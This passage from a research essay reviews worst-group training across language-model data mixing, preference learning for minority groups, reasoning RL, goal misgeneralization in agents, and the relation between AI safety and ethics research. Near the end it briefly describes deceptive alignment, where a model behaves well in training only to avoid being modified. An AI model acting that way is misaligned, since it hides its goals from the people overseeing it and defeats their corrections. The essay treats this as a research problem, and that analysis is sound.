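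Xie and colleagues write that DRO can improve fairness, citing Hashimoto and colleagues' 2018 paper, but their own experiments don't test this. A source such as the web contains text by and about many groups of people, so perplexity on the whole source can fall even if results for some groups are poor.

Other researchers found that the weights transfer less well than this success suggests. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared two sets of DoReMi weights for the Pile, calculated with different vocabularies. One set improved perplexity by 2.6% over the default proportions, and the other gave no improvement. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) found that DoReMi's results depended heavily on the proportions used to train the reference model. At the largest scale tested, the final model's loss on programming problems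 was 1.20 when those proportions followed the size of each source and 3.74 when they were equal.

*Aioli* (2024) describes DoReMi and several other methods as versions of one procedure that differ in how they estimate the mixture's effect on each source's loss, so minimizing the worst case is only one way to choose a mixture. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) and *GEM* (2026) still use DoReMi as a baseline for newer methods. In *GEM*, DoReMi's two small models each trained on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, DoReMi used about nine times as much as a competing method that trained 256 tiny models.

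### People who want different answers

Developers commonly adapt language models to their users through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward, while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model.

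A single reward model learns an average. If 80% of people prefer long answers and 20% prefer short ones, it will rank the long answer first for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the resulting language model must fall short for some groups, and that the minimum shortfall is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. They propose maximizing the reward of the worst-off group instead:

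$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here π is the language model, r<sub>u</sub>(x, y) is the reward that group u gives to answer y to prompt x, and the last term penalizes moving away from the original model π<sub>ref</sub>. The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best fits their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. The developer must choose the number of groups and have enough comparisons from each person.

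Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the choices of one group with 67% accuracy and the other with 70%. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and only 42%, worse than guessing, for the minority. They then compared language models by how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to the original model's. The table gives this win rate for the worse-off of two groups, in percent.

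| Simulated groups | One reward model, ratio 10:1 | One reward model, ratio 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45.1 | 52.0 | 57.5 |
| Second pair | 46.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Third pair | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from evenly split users, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Balancing the groups accounts for more than half of the improvement over the first column, much as on the image benchmarks. The remaining advantage is 0.8 to 5.5 points, but with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the results don't establish that the worst-case objective adds anything to balanced data.

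The objective also requires a developer to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them, but people's choices don't determine that scale. Choices reveal only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for one group changes none of its predicted choices, but it could prevent the group from ever counting as the worst off. *MPO* (2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF a generalization of methods that combine several rewards with fixed weights, and says both approaches have notable practical limitations.

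Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the problem of scale by comparing prediction losses, which depend only on differences between answers. Their method also dispenses with a separate reward model:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big],\qquad h_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}.$$

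Group g preferred the answer y<sub>w</sub> and rejected y<sub>l</sub>. The quantity h is large when training has raised the probability of y<sub>w</sub> more than that of y<sub>l</sub>. The logistic function σ turns h into a probability. As in group DRO, a group's weight grows with its losses.

The prompt x<sub>g</sub> names the group, so the model can give different answers to different groups. The groups therefore compete mainly for the model's limited capacity to learn, whereas a MaxMin-RLHF model must give one answer that everyone can accept.

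Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small language model. Over five runs, the worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than with the standard method, and losses were more even across countries. But they treated the most common answer in each country as the preferred one, so the experiment addresses differences between countries and ignores minorities within them. They add that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

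### Difficult questions as groups

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason. The standard method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the average for that question. The paper groups questions by how often the model currently solves them. One version of its method gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The other samples more answers to questions where extra answers are most informative, while keeping the average number of answers fixed.

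In tests on mathematics problems with three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, both versions raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to the standard method. If the standard method solved half of the problems, a 10% gain would bring the share to 55%. The groups change as the model improves, and none consists of people or of conditions in which someone will later use the model.

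| Method | Groups | Main use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Topic CVaR | Topics of text | Robustness to a changed mix of topics |
| DoReMi | Sources of text | Faster training |
| MaxMin-RLHF | People with similar preferences | Fairness |
| Group robust preference optimization | Countries | Fairness |
| Group DRO for reasoning | Questions of similar difficulty | More capable models |

Andrew Critch predicted in 2020 that progress on robustness would mostly help companies deploy AI sooner. DoReMi and the work on reasoning fit that prediction fairly well, since they make training cheaper or models more capable. None of the five methods was designed to make a model pursue the goal its developers intended.

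### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can remain competent in new conditions and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues showed this in a video game where an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

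This resembles a spurious correlation. Going to the end of the level earned the reward in training, just as a water background usually indicated a waterbird. In Waterbirds, however, 5% of waterbirds are on land, so the data contain examples in which the correlation fails, while the coin agent's training contained none.

Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in a share *s* of training levels. An agent that seeks the coin always succeeds, and one that seeks the end succeeds in a share 1 − *s* of levels. If *s* is 1%, their success rates in standard training differ by only one percentage point. If the developer treats the levels with a moved coin as a group, the agents' success rates on that group are 100% and 0%, so group DRO strongly favours the right goal. If *s* is zero, both agents succeed in every level, and no weighting of the levels can distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues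 found that the failure became less common when they placed the coin at random in a small share of training levels.

Worst-group training therefore needs examples in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and some way to find them. A developer who knows that the coin's position matters can label those levels, but could also create more of them. Without labels, the developer can look for the levels where the agent fails, as in Just Train Twice. This works in the game because the reward depends on reaching the coin. It would not work if the people or programs assigning the reward couldn't tell that the agent had done the wrong thing.

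A worst-case objective for agents also has to allow for impossible levels, which would otherwise receive all the weight. One solution is to minimize the largest regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. Varshney used the same kind of formula for unknown conditions in 2016, and the baselines of Oren and colleagues serve a similar purpose. In 2025 Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied minimax regret to goal misgeneralization. They proved that it rules out the failure under certain conditions where maximizing average reward does not. In small grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more resistant to the failure than training on random levels, though they did not always prevent it. This is direct evidence for the safety reading, but it comes from simple environments, and the method still requires levels in which the goals lead to different behavior.

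### Learning more than one explanation

If the training data support several explanations equally well, a developer can try to learn them all and choose between them later. Lee and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data, and uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to push their predictions apart:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_m}\ \sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j} I\big(f_i(X');f_j(X')\big).$$

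L is the loss on the labelled data, X′ stands for the unlabelled inputs, and I is mutual information, which is zero when two classifiers' predictions are independent. If every labelled waterbird is on water but the unlabelled photographs include waterbirds on land, one classifier can learn to rely on the background and another on the bird. Labelling a few photographs on which they disagree then shows which classifier to keep.

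Lee and colleagues found classifiers that relied on the intended features in several image and text tasks, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the spurious feature matched the label in every training example. Group DRO can't solve those versions, because two of the four groups have no training examples. Instead of group labels, Lee and colleagues' method uses unlabelled data from the new conditions and a small amount of later supervision. For the coin game, the unlabelled data would be levels with the coin in other places and no record of whether reaching it earned a reward. Developers still have to obtain examples of the new conditions, and the more features an input has, the more ways the classifiers can differ without any of them learning the intended feature.

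In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe related methods that train several models to rely on different features. One method does this within the training environment by measuring how similarly the models' predictions respond to changes in the input. This method doesn't need data from the new conditions, but it can't show which model will work there.

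### Formal reductions

Liu and colleagues argue that certain kinds of distribution shift and certain safety problems reduce to each other, so methods for one can be applied to the other. One reduction starts from the condition behind invariant risk minimization, that examples with the same representation have the same chance of a positive label in every environment. If the environments are demographic groups and the representation is a risk score, this condition becomes test fairness, a form of sufficiency. Creager and colleagues had already drawn essentially the same link.

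The reduction assumes that the protected attribute serves as the environment and that the invariance holds exactly, whereas practical methods only approximate it. Liu and colleagues extend the result to the model's final score if the representation keeps everything useful for predicting the label and nothing else. The final step must also assign different scores to people with different risks. Suppose some borrowers have a 60% chance of repaying and others an 80% chance, and a classifier gives them all the same score. If 90% of one group are the riskier borrowers and 90% of the other are the safer ones, the repayment rates at that score are 62% and 78%, so test fairness fails.

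Their definition of environmental change also assumes a stable feature that predicts the label about as well as the whole input does in every environment. Colored MNIST doesn't fit, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. The definition leaves out cases where relying on the stable feature lowers accuracy, which are among the hardest for a developer.

They also draw a connection to inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. They treat predicting the label from the whole input as the intended objective and predicting it from a spurious feature as the learned one. When the spurious correlation changes, the two objectives lead to different predictions. They give the example of a driving agent that has seen traffic jams only in daylight and learns to associate jams with light.

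This connection is much looser than the one with test fairness. Inner alignment is defined in words, so there is no equation from which to derive the result. Under this reading, a bird classifier that relies on the background has an inner alignment failure, even though it does not plan or pursue goals. Liu and colleagues limit the claim to prediction tasks and leave its extension to agents and language models for future work. The connection gives researchers a reason to try using methods for spurious correlations against goal misgeneralization, but no guarantee that they will work.

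Deceptive alignment, in which a model recognizes the training objective and behaves well only to avoid being modified, is harder still. Such a model could have a low loss in every training group, so worst-group training would have nothing to correct. Liu and colleagues say that research on this problem still consists mostly of conceptual analysis, evaluations and early attempts at mitigation.

Their definition of AI safety is also broad, covering fairness, security, trustworthiness and wide access to AI research. Under this definition, a proof that invariant learning gives test fairness counts as a link between distribution shift and AI safety. The proof supports the formal reading of the original claim but does not address advanced AI.

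### Whether the research communities joined

Shared mathematics could have brought safety and ethics researchers together even where the methods fell short. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) studied collaboration between the two fields in 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields, so a few researchers could greatly affect how connected the fields appear.

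The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each field. If the two were equally large and researchers chose partners at random, half of collaborations would stay within one field. If one field had 90% of the researchers, 82% of collaborations would. Roytburg and Miller's network analysis is better evidence of separation because it shows that researchers from different fields were further apart in the co-author network and less likely to be connected at all.

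*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looks for common interests that co-authorship can miss, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. It combines automatic topic analysis with manual coding of the risks and remedies that the papers discuss. Both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, while safety papers tried to anticipate risks from AI's growing capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields work together on shared problems without first settling their philosophical differences. They warn against having one field handle fairness and the other alignment, because problems that involve both can then go unnoticed.

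Their main examples of common ground do not include distribution shift or worst-case training, but the study's choice of papers made a link through DRO hard to find. Its 1,770 ethics papers all came from two specialist conferences, while Hashimoto and colleagues published their 2018 fairness paper at a general machine learning conference. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review, 35 organizations and individual researchers. Both collections may omit work that treats fairness and distribution shift as one technical problem.
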